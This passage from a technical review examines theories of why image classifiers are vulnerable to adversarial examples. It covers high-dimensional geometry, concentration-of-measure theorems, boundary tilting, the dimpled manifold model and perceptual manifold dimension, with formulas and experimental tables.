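| Data | Natural images contain patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. |
| Training | Gradient descent prefers vulnerable solutions to robust ones that fit the data equally well. |
| Representation | Features share directions inside the network, so changing one affects others. |
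| Function | The decision boundary runs close to natural inputs. |

These claims could all be true. Stevinson and colleagues connect several of them: correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features, the arrangement determines which features interfere, and the interference determines which perturbations work. A claim about the function may add little unless we can also explain why the boundary is where it is. Without that explanation, "the boundary is close" only restates that small perturbations succeed.

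Researchers also disagree about whether fragility belongs to the patterns in the data or depends on how a network encodes them. If it belongs to the patterns, two networks that rely on the same ones should be vulnerable to the same changes. Stevinson and colleagues hold instead that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether the direction that represents it overlaps with the directions that determine the class. Training networks to use the same patterns but encode them differently could show which view is right, although it would be hard to verify that the patterns were the same.

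### Buckner's case for a theory of artefacts

Much of the debate at the level of data has been about whether networks respond to meaningless noise or to real information that people cannot see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 that some of the patterns networks respond to may be artefacts. Like lens flares, artefacts are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

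Buckner also uses an example from mathematics. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot correctly shows where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal's height. It might help someone measure the timing of a heartbeat, but using the same signal to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake. On this view, whether a classifier should rely on a pattern that predicts the class in natural images depends on where the pattern came from and what the classifier is for.

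Pictures from early image generators contained faint checkerboards, which researchers traced to the way certain layers build up an image. A different method of enlarging the image reduced the pattern. Buckner wants similar work on adversarial examples, starting with a classification of the features involved and of the architectures and training settings that produce them. Goh (2019) had already described two kinds of useful but fragile feature in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. The first combines many features that are useless individually, and the second mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner regards the second kind as a likely artefact, because the robust part alone would predict at least as well.

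Buckner also suggests training many different systems on the same data, arguing that a pattern they all learn is less likely to be an artefact. Most image networks share gradient descent and many design choices, though, which weakens this evidence because a shared method can produce a shared artefact. Superposition could be one such artefact, since the overlap between features comes partly from how networks compress information, and Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlaps in networks that started from different random weights.

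The closest thing to a published reply is *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024), which responds to a related paper, Buckner (2021). Buckner argued that networks may classify adversarial examples correctly, or at least that comparing them with people is unfair. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot indicate that an image looks like one thing but is another. Boge objects that this argument relies on selected adversarial examples, those that still partly match human perception. In other cases there is no such match. For instance, heavier simulated snow hides more of an object from a person but does not reliably cause more errors in a network. The weak agreement reported in the eLife paper also supports Boge's objection.

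Boge takes up Buckner's earlier idea that networks may use predictive features that people cannot understand, and thinks it raises a problem for science. A network might predict correctly using a feature that researchers don't yet have a concept for. Researchers would then have the predictions without understanding why they were right.

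## High-dimensional geometry and the question of inevitability

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a colour photograph of 400 by 400 pixels is a point in one of 480,000. Several explanations attribute adversarial examples to this high dimensionality. They range from the mild claim that it lets many tiny changes add up to a large one, to the bolder claim that it makes adversarial examples inevitable for every classifier, however well trained.

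### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$. The fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attack, shifts this score by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

Suppose there are 3,072 weights, all of size 1. The worst-case shift in the score is $3{,}072\,\epsilon$. If the attacker instead chose the sign of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,\epsilon$, or about $55\,\epsilon$. The worst-case perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as a random one of the same size. For an image with 480,000 values, the ratio is almost 700.

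Earlier accounts attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that sums like this one are enough to produce them, and that deep networks are nearly linear because designers choose components that are easy to train.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If two classes differ by $s$ in every input value, in the direction that the weights favour, their scores differ by $s\sum_i|w_i|$. A perturbation then reaches the midpoint when $\epsilon$ is $s/2$, whether the image has 3,072 values or 480,000. Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear classifiers that tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using images of 28 by 28 and 200 by 200 pixels. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of about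 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100-pixel image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half at least mid-grey, which would make the image ambiguous to a person as well. On real digits, the perturbations that fool linear classifiers are plainly visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs look like fine-grained noise instead.

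The linear argument still explains why computed perturbations affect a network's output so much more than random ones, and why a single gradient step often works. It doesn't explain why a network relies on differences so small that a few brightness levels can cancel them. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, boundary tilting, concerns where the decision boundary runs outside the natural data.

### Concentration of measure

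The bolder version makes no assumption about how the classifier works. It relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to every large set. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere covers 50% of the surface. Adding a band that reaches 5.7 degrees south of the equator (a tenth of the globe's radius) raises the share to 55%. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a band of the same width takes in practically everything, leaving out less than one part in a million. In general, the share left out is at most

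$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\epsilon$ is the width of the band on a sphere of radius 1.

If a set covers at least half of the sphere, however irregular it is, adding all points within $\epsilon$ of it produces a set at least as large as the one we get by expanding a hemisphere in the same way. This is called an isoperimetric inequality, and it lets a proof cover every classifier at once. If the inputs that a classifier does not label "cat" cover at least half of the sphere, nearly every input that it does label "cat" lies within a short step of them.

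### From error rates to distances

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on data whose distribution they knew exactly. In 500 dimensions, points on a sphere of radius 1 belonged to one class and points on a sphere of radius 1.3 to the other. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet a gradient search restricted to the sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

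Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for any model. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Three quite different networks all came close to the limit, so on this problem they were about as robust as their accuracy allowed.

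Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any space where probability concentrates. Concentration implies first that at least half of all inputs lie within a short distance of the region of errors, and then that nearly all inputs lie within a further short distance of that half. For a string of $n$ independent symbols, the number of changes needed to reach an error grows only like $\sqrt n$.

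Both results apply only to classifiers that make some errors. On the spheres, a simpler network given fresh data throughout its training learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. Real images also seem to leave more room for improving robustness than the spheres do. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the region is 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7% errors, the average distance from an image to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow about five times the robustness at a similar error rate.

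### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Other proofs count any change of prediction and so need no errors to begin with. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns $d$ random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, into an image. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far the image can move when the random numbers change. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images within a distance $\eta$ of a different prediction is at least

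$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)} .$$

At $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. On the scale Fawzi and colleagues use, a typical image has length about $\sqrt d$, so $2L$ is a small change when $d$ is large and the generator is smooth. The same bound would apply to the classes people see. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with very many random inputs.

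They also compared the limit with real networks, using a generator for CIFAR-10 with 100 random inputs. According to the bound, a perturbation of 10% of the image's length can fool a classifier on at least a quarter of images. An undefended network was fooled by a perturbation 500 times smaller, at 0.02%. Adversarial training raised the figure to 0.2%. Thus the theorem is compatible with the vulnerability of real networks but accounts for very little of it.

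Another comparison in the same experiment suggests a cause other than geometry. When the perturbed image had to be one that the generator could produce, fooling the undefended network took a perturbation of 0.59% of the image's length, about 30 times as large as when any perturbation was allowed. Fawzi and colleagues proved that one can always modify a classifier, without changing its answers on generated images, so that this ratio is at most 2. Most of the 30-fold gap is therefore avoidable in principle.

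Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, needed no generator. They treated images as points in the cube of all lists of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and assumed only a limit $U$ on how densely a class packs into any part of it. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U=1$. Suppose that a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class. Then for a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example exists within an $L_2$ distance of $\epsilon$, is at least

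$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

At $\epsilon=1$ the fraction is 0.0069. With $U=1$ the bound is 0.993, so nearly every image is vulnerable to a perturbation that changes a CIFAR-10 image's values by less than 5 brightness levels on average. But the bound guarantees nothing once $U$ reaches about 145. A density of 145 is easy to exceed in high dimensions, since a class that used 99.8% of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions would have a density of about 470. For the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even when $U=1$.

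Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that dimension was the cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the length of the image. But networks with standard training became much more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, so the weakness must come from the training. With adversarial training, robustness scaled roughly as the theorem predicts. They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions, and found that networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to its more varied images, which fill more of the space and so have a lower $U$.

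### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the density assumption around and asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer involves localized classes, meaning classes that keep nearly all their probability in a tiny part of the space. (They call such classes "concentrated", which invites confusion with concentration of measure.) A class is localized if some set $S$ contains all but a share $b$ of its probability and satisfies

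$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C e^{-an}$$

for some constant $C$. The volume has to shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions $n$ grows, at a rate $a$ that depends on the size of the perturbations.

A classifier can be robust only if at least one class is localized. For example, suppose a classifier assigns a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions to some class. The inputs that are safe from perturbations of length $a$ form a smaller ball of radius $1-a$, which has only $(1-a)^n$ of the volume. With $a=0.01$ and 3,072 dimensions, that is less than one part in a trillion. Unless almost all of the class's images lie in this smaller ball, many of them will be vulnerable.

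Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition, strong localization, requires the classes to be separated as well as localized, because localization alone allows two tiny classes to lie next to each other. If the regions that contain the classes lie more than $2a$ apart, a classifier can give each input the class of the nearest region, and no perturbation up to length $a$ will change its answer for an image inside its class's region.

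### Changing only the resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested these assumptions on real images in June 2026. Comparing digits with photographs changes both the content and the number of dimensions, so they shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. This varied the input from 12,288 to 480,000 values while the subject stayed the same. They used three datasets and four kinds of network: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small, ResNet-50, and CLIP's image encoder with a small classifier on top. They tested each network undefended, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step. With a separate model for each resolution, that made 192 models.

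To estimate how much space a class occupies, they put a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and calculated

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}}{n}.$$

In all three datasets, $\lambda$ rose with resolution, although even a constant $\lambda$ would mean that the volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. The table also gives the typical change per colour value that fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change is converted from mean squared error to brightness levels.

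| Dataset | Average $\lambda$ at 32 and 96 pixels a side | Change needed at 64 and 400 pixels a side |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 4,500 images | 0.80, 2.91 | 6.6, 1.7 levels |
| Food-30: 30 dishes, 15,000 images | 0.82, 2.27 | 4.5, 1.9 levels |
| ResynthDB: pictures from 10 AI image generators, 17,411 images | 1.28, 2.70 | 2.2, 0.4 levels |

For VegSeed, the average side of the box fell from about 45% of the pixel range to about 5%. The estimate requires more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used lower resolutions and generated at least 30,000 flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered images per class. At 96 pixels a side there are 27,648 dimensions, barely fewer than the images. A box fitted to so few images tends to be too thin, which may explain part of the rise in $\lambda$.

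Even the lowest values of $\lambda$ are far too high for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to give a guarantee. In high dimensions, their bound requires $\pi\gamma$ to exceed $\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the mean squared change per pixel value. Typical attacks in the study had a $\gamma$ of 0.0001 or less, so $\pi\gamma$ was at most about 0.0003. For $\pi\gamma$ to reach a $\lambda$ of 0.80, an attacker would have to change each pixel value by about half of the pixel range.

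The study therefore confirms that trained networks become easier to fool as resolution rises, but it also shows that the usual theorem can't be the reason. The mean squared change needed to fool them fell by a factor of 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 23 for ResynthDB. It would have fallen by a factor of 39 if a perturbation of the same total $L_2$ length had sufficed at every resolution, as the theorem suggests for a fixed $U$. If higher resolution had only magnified the images, as with the enlarged digits, the best achievable robustness per pixel would not have changed.

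The number of inputs to the network can't be the full explanation either. CLIP's encoder resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, yet the mean squared change that fooled the undefended CLIP model on VegSeed still fell tenfold. Localization also doesn't prove that a much more robust classifier exists for these images, because the classes would also have to be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that generally infeasible to check for real images.

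### The cost of choosing the wrong class

So far the attacker has accepted any wrong answer. One might expect it to be much harder to make a network give a particular wrong answer, since the target class may occupy only a small part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, under the same density assumption, the extra cost is limited. If every class occupies at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, an additional $L_2$ distance of about

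$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

is enough to expand the target region to half of the cube, after which the usual argument applies. For a share of one tenth the extra distance is 0.86, and for one thousandth it is 1.48. Neither figure depends on the number of dimensions, so for a fixed change per pixel the extra cost becomes relatively smaller as images grow.

In their experiments, choosing the target class raised the mean squared change by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9 on average, so each value had to move 1.5 to 2 times as far. For the hardest target class, the factor was 3 to 6.5. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the average factor fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 for Food-30. For ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then climbed to 3.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical error there, because the perturbations were so small. Targeted attacks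 work with small changes in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why, since it assumes the same low density that the images lack.

### Why random noise does so little

Geometry better explains why networks tolerate random noise. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and could fool them on about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to a set multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 worked for only 0.17% of these images when the limit was twice that length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, with 150,528 input values, perturbations up to ten times as long worked for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images with one network and 1.4% with another.

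If the decision boundary near an image is flat, only the part of a perturbation that points at the boundary brings the image closer to it. In a random direction, that part is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ of the perturbation's length. For a CIFAR-10 image, random noise would have to be roughly 55 times as long as the best attack to cross the boundary routinely. Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of crossing with shorter noise falls exponentially with dimension. With a single flat boundary, noise ten times as long as the best attack would cause almost no errors, so the 41% on CIFAR-10 must have another cause. The boundary may curve towards the image or approach it from several sides, or the attacks may have missed the shortest perturbation.

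For the same reason, training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes as large as those their attack made, and the error rate under attack was still 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random noise barely reduced vulnerability and lowered accuracy a lot.

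Noise that is large enough does cause some errors, and these may be connected to adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues suggested the link in 2018, and a 2019 paper by Ford, Gilmer and two co-authors called adversarial examples "a natural consequence of test error in noise" in its title. Add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every value of an image, and suppose that the network misclassifies a share $p$ of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the original image is

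$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the distance $r$ to the boundary is 0.23, less than half the usual $L_2$ perturbation limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, although the noise has a length of about 5.5. To move the boundary out to 0.5, the network would need an error rate in this noise of about 1 in 3.5 million.

The isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within $r$ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. It applies because Gaussian noise concentrates, whether or not natural images do. The guarantee holds for every classifier with the same error rate in the noise, so a network that makes even occasional mistakes in moderate noise must have adversarial examples close to most noisy images. Extending the result to the clean image requires a boundary that is at least roughly flat, and the inequality doesn't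 explain why the network makes mistakes in the noise.

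## Decision boundaries away from natural data

Standard training checks a network's answers only on natural images, which fill a minute part of the input space. If the 3,072 numbers that make up a small color image are chosen at random, the result almost always looks like television static. Natural images lie on or near the data manifold, a region with far fewer dimensions than the input space, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) models each class as a separate manifold. A decision boundary has to separate the classes on the manifold, but training puts few constraints on where it runs elsewhere. Several explanations attribute adversarial examples to this lack of constraint.

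### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin argue that a boundary can separate the data well and still lean over until it runs close to all of it. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates. The sign of $x$, which has a standard deviation of 1, determines the class. The other coordinate, $z$, hardly varies and has a standard deviation of 0.001. The obvious boundary is the line $x=0$, and an input at $x=1$, $z=0$ lies at a distance of 1 from it. Tilting the line by an angle $\theta$ gives the boundary

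$$x\cos\theta+z\sin\theta=0$$

and shortens the distance to $\cos\theta$. At 81 degrees the distance is 0.16, and at 89 degrees it is 0.017. An attacker can then change the predicted class by moving the input almost entirely along $z$.

Tilting barely affects accuracy, because natural inputs vary so little along $z$. If both coordinates follow bell curves, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of 0.2% of inputs, and increasing it from 9 to 89 degrees changes 1.8%. If $z$ did not vary at all, no tilt below 90 degrees would change any predictions.

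Tanay and Griffin suspect that overfitting causes the tilt. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, varying the penalty on large weights (regularisation). With a strong penalty, the weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the line between the average 3 and the average 7. With a weak penalty, they pointed about 83 degrees away from it, and test errors rose. The perturbations that fooled these overfitted classifiers were smaller and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks.

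The penalty works only if it applies to the pixels themselves. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training so that every direction had equal variance, the best classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test images, yet a change of length about $10^{-18}$ could alter its answer. A deep network transforms its input many times, so a penalty on its weights might also fail to prevent tilting.

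It is unclear whether overfitting tilts the decision boundaries of deep networks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. More data lowered the test error, but white-box attacks succeeded about as often. The $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, could have hidden modest gains in robustness, but the average size of the perturbations on photographs of faces led to the same conclusion. If overfitting were the main cause, more data should have made the networks more robust.

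The decision boundary's tilt could have another cause. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep the gradient, and therefore the perturbations, closer to the data manifold.

### The dimpled manifold

A deep network's boundary can bend as well as tilt. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet with images of cats and guacamole scattered over it. They argue that training produces a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, even though vertical walls could also separate the two classes.

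"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. At first the boundary has a random orientation and may pass well above or below the sheet on which natural images lie. Each correction pulls the boundary towards the images it misclassifies, so within a few passes through the data it lies close to the sheet. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. The dimples can stay shallow because the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, which also means that a tiny perturbation in that direction can change the class.

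On this account, perturbations look like noise because they lead off the manifold rather than towards real images of guacamole. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which takes more work and may reduce accuracy where the boundary has to bend sharply.

Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain why networks can learn from attacked images with the wrong labels. Suppose that the first network's boundary runs $\epsilon$ below the cats and $\epsilon$ above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by $2\epsilon$ and each guacamole image up by $2\epsilon$. A second network, trained with the labels swapped, has to keep the lowered cats below its boundary and the raised guacamole above it. If its boundary also passes $\epsilon$ from its training images, it matches the first network's boundary and classifies the original images correctly. But a flat boundary at the height of the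 original sheet would fit the mislabelled images equally well, with twice the margin, and would be useless on the originals. The explanation therefore requires the second boundary to stay close to the displaced images, which Shamir and colleagues illustrate with a diagram but do not measure.

Clinging and dimpling appeared in small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary was already small at the start of training, fell during the first few passes through the training data, and then fluctuated.

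For real images they had to approximate the manifold. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it, and took the directions in which the rebuilt image moves when the code changes. They then measured how much of a perturbation lay along the manifold, and how much further an attack had to go if it could move only along it:

| Images | Manifold and input dimensions | Perturbation's length divided by its length along the manifold | Same ratio for a random direction | Extra distance for an attack along the manifold |
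|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, planes and cars | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet, goldfish and white sharks | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 times |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is almost any direction in a space this large. For a manifold of $k$ dimensions in a space of $n$, a random perturbation is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its component along the manifold, and only the CIFAR-10 perturbations exceed that ratio. The longer distances along the manifold are also weak evidence, because if the boundary is roughly flat, confining an attack to any $k$ random directions lengthens it by about the same factor.

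The approximation is also coarse compared with the attacks. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by an average $L_2$ distance of 7.88, while an unrestricted attack needed only about 0.30. (The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would put the distance at about 0.55, still longer than the attack.)

One of the model's predictions fits badly with other experiments. Shamir and colleagues suggest that training on random noise should also deepen the dimples, since most directions lead off the manifold. But Goodfellow and colleagues, and later Sutton and colleagues, found that such training barely helps. The manifold of CIFAR-10 images has thousands of directions at right angles to it, compared with one for a sheet in a room, and random noise spreads over all of them. Shamir and colleagues name transfer between models as the main problem they leave open.

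### Weights that training never changes

For a simple case, mathematicians have proved that training leaves a network sensitive to changes off the manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks of the form

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

where the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. Training changes only the weights $w_i$, which start at random values. All training inputs lie in a flat subspace, the simplest kind of manifold.

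Gradient descent changes each $w_i$ by adding and subtracting multiples of the training inputs. The inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of $w_i$ at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting value. For example, if one corner pixel is zero in every training image, the weights on that pixel never change, but an attacker who brightens the pixel still changes the network's output.

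Tanay and Griffin found that the decision boundaries of their digit classifiers never tilted along directions in which the training images did not vary, because those directions contained nothing to overfit. Such directions can still affect a neural network's output, because its weights don't start at zero.

Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $\ell$ the number outside the subspace, and $k$ the number of neurons active at an input $x$. With high probability, the part of the gradient at right angles to the subspace has a length of at least

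$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images had no component in the other 2,856 and half the neurons were active, the gradient would have a length of at least 0.48, however many images the network had trained on. When input values are around 1 in size, the input's length grows like $\sqrt d$. The outputs closest to zero grow much more slowly, because training practically stops once every output is large enough. In high dimensions, a change that is small compared with the input can therefore reverse the output's sign.

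A steep gradient alone doesn't prove this, since the slope might flatten out. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that moving along a single direction can change the predicted class of any input in the subspace. Only the sign of the direction and the distance depend on the input. But the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With the CIFAR-10 numbers and a quarter of the neurons contributing to the attack, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 47 times the network's output, while the image has a length of about 55. The proof also requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which here allows at most eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their method.

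Longer training doesn't remove the leftover weights. Even where gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, it can be very slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) proved in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that, for a network of two neurons, the remaining gap shrinks like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

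Melamed and colleagues prove that two changes to training make the gradient off the subspace small:

- **Smaller starting weights.** If their standard deviation is $1/(\sqrt2\,d)$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt d$, the gradient off the subspace is at most $1/\sqrt d$. At that slope, an attack has to be about as long as the input itself.
- **$L_2$ regularisation.** A penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, about 2% of their original size remains after 80,000 steps.

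In experiments with three-layer networks, smaller starting weights moved the boundary further away in directions off the subspace and made unrestricted attacks harder. They had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, so the vulnerability to those attacks must have another cause.

The leftover weights don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks either. These weights are random, so two networks with different starting values should have unrelated weak directions. It is also unclear how much of the argument holds on a curved manifold, where different images can train the weights in different directions. Melamed and colleagues leave that case open.

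### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If adversarial examples worked only because they left the manifold, an attacker who stayed on it would fail. Stutz and colleagues tested this on images they made by shifting, rotating and stretching letters from 1,000 fonts with a known procedure, so they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples left it almost at right angles, and the nearest point on it was nearly always the original image. As with the dimpled manifold, a random perturbation would give much the same result.

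Stutz and colleagues then searched on the manifold itself, changing the code from which a generator produces the image rather than the pixels. They used handwritten characters, clothing and faces, and trained a separate generator for each class so that the true class should stay the same. The attack succeeded on all of these, though its examples were much harder to find than those from pixel attacks and usually changed the pixels more. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Some of the examples probably lay slightly off the true manifold, because the generators were imperfect.

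Attacks restricted to the data manifold succeeded less often as the training set grew and the test error fell. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors, which a search finds faster than random testing would. More data did not reduce the success of unrestricted attacks, so the two kinds of adversarial example probably have different causes.

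Salvatore and colleagues cite these results as a reason why leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples. That holds if the explanation has to cover every adversarial example, but the results are weaker evidence against the claim that the smallest perturbations lead off the manifold. Still, Gilmer and colleagues found in their experiments with spheres that errors on the manifold can also be close to correctly classified points.

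### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of the whole input space a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as every input to which it gives that class with a confidence above 0.9:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

They sample it with the same kind of search they ran on CLIP, starting from uniform random noise, following the gradient of $\ln p(c\mid x)$, and stopping as soon as the confidence passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways.

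The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 10 if the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second is more than 10% further away than the first with probability $1.1^{-d}$, which is 39% for 10 dimensions and 0.007% for 100. The method needs exponentially many samples in high dimensions, so its results there are lower bounds.

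| Network and input size | Participation ratio: network, natural images | Nearest-neighbour estimate: network, natural images |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 3,072 values | about 3,060, 10 | at least 500, 20 |
| CLIP with "a photo of a cat", 3,072 values | 2,650, 10 | at least 412, 21 |
| CLIP with captions of scenes, 150,528 values | over 135,000, 20 | at least 3,450, 45 |

For CLIP, where the threshold is a similarity score of 0.6 instead of a confidence, a caption of meaningless letters gave about the same dimension as real captions. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment". They propose that this gap causes adversarial examples because, if a network's "cat" region fills nearly all of the input space, every image of a dog must lie close to it.

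This predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. Measured by participation ratio, it was still about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from the starting noise to the manifold rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random noise images is 512. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

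### Whether high dimension explains closeness

If a network gives an image a confidence of 0.95, its confidence stays above 0.9 after any sufficiently small change in any direction. Every nonempty perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, even in the most robust network. The set of images that people would call cats also has full dimension, since faint noise does not hide a cat. The dimension estimates describe how widely the samples spread, and the estimates for people cover only a collection of photographs.

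Nor does high dimension guarantee closeness. Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and an effective radius $R$. The average squared distance from a random point is about

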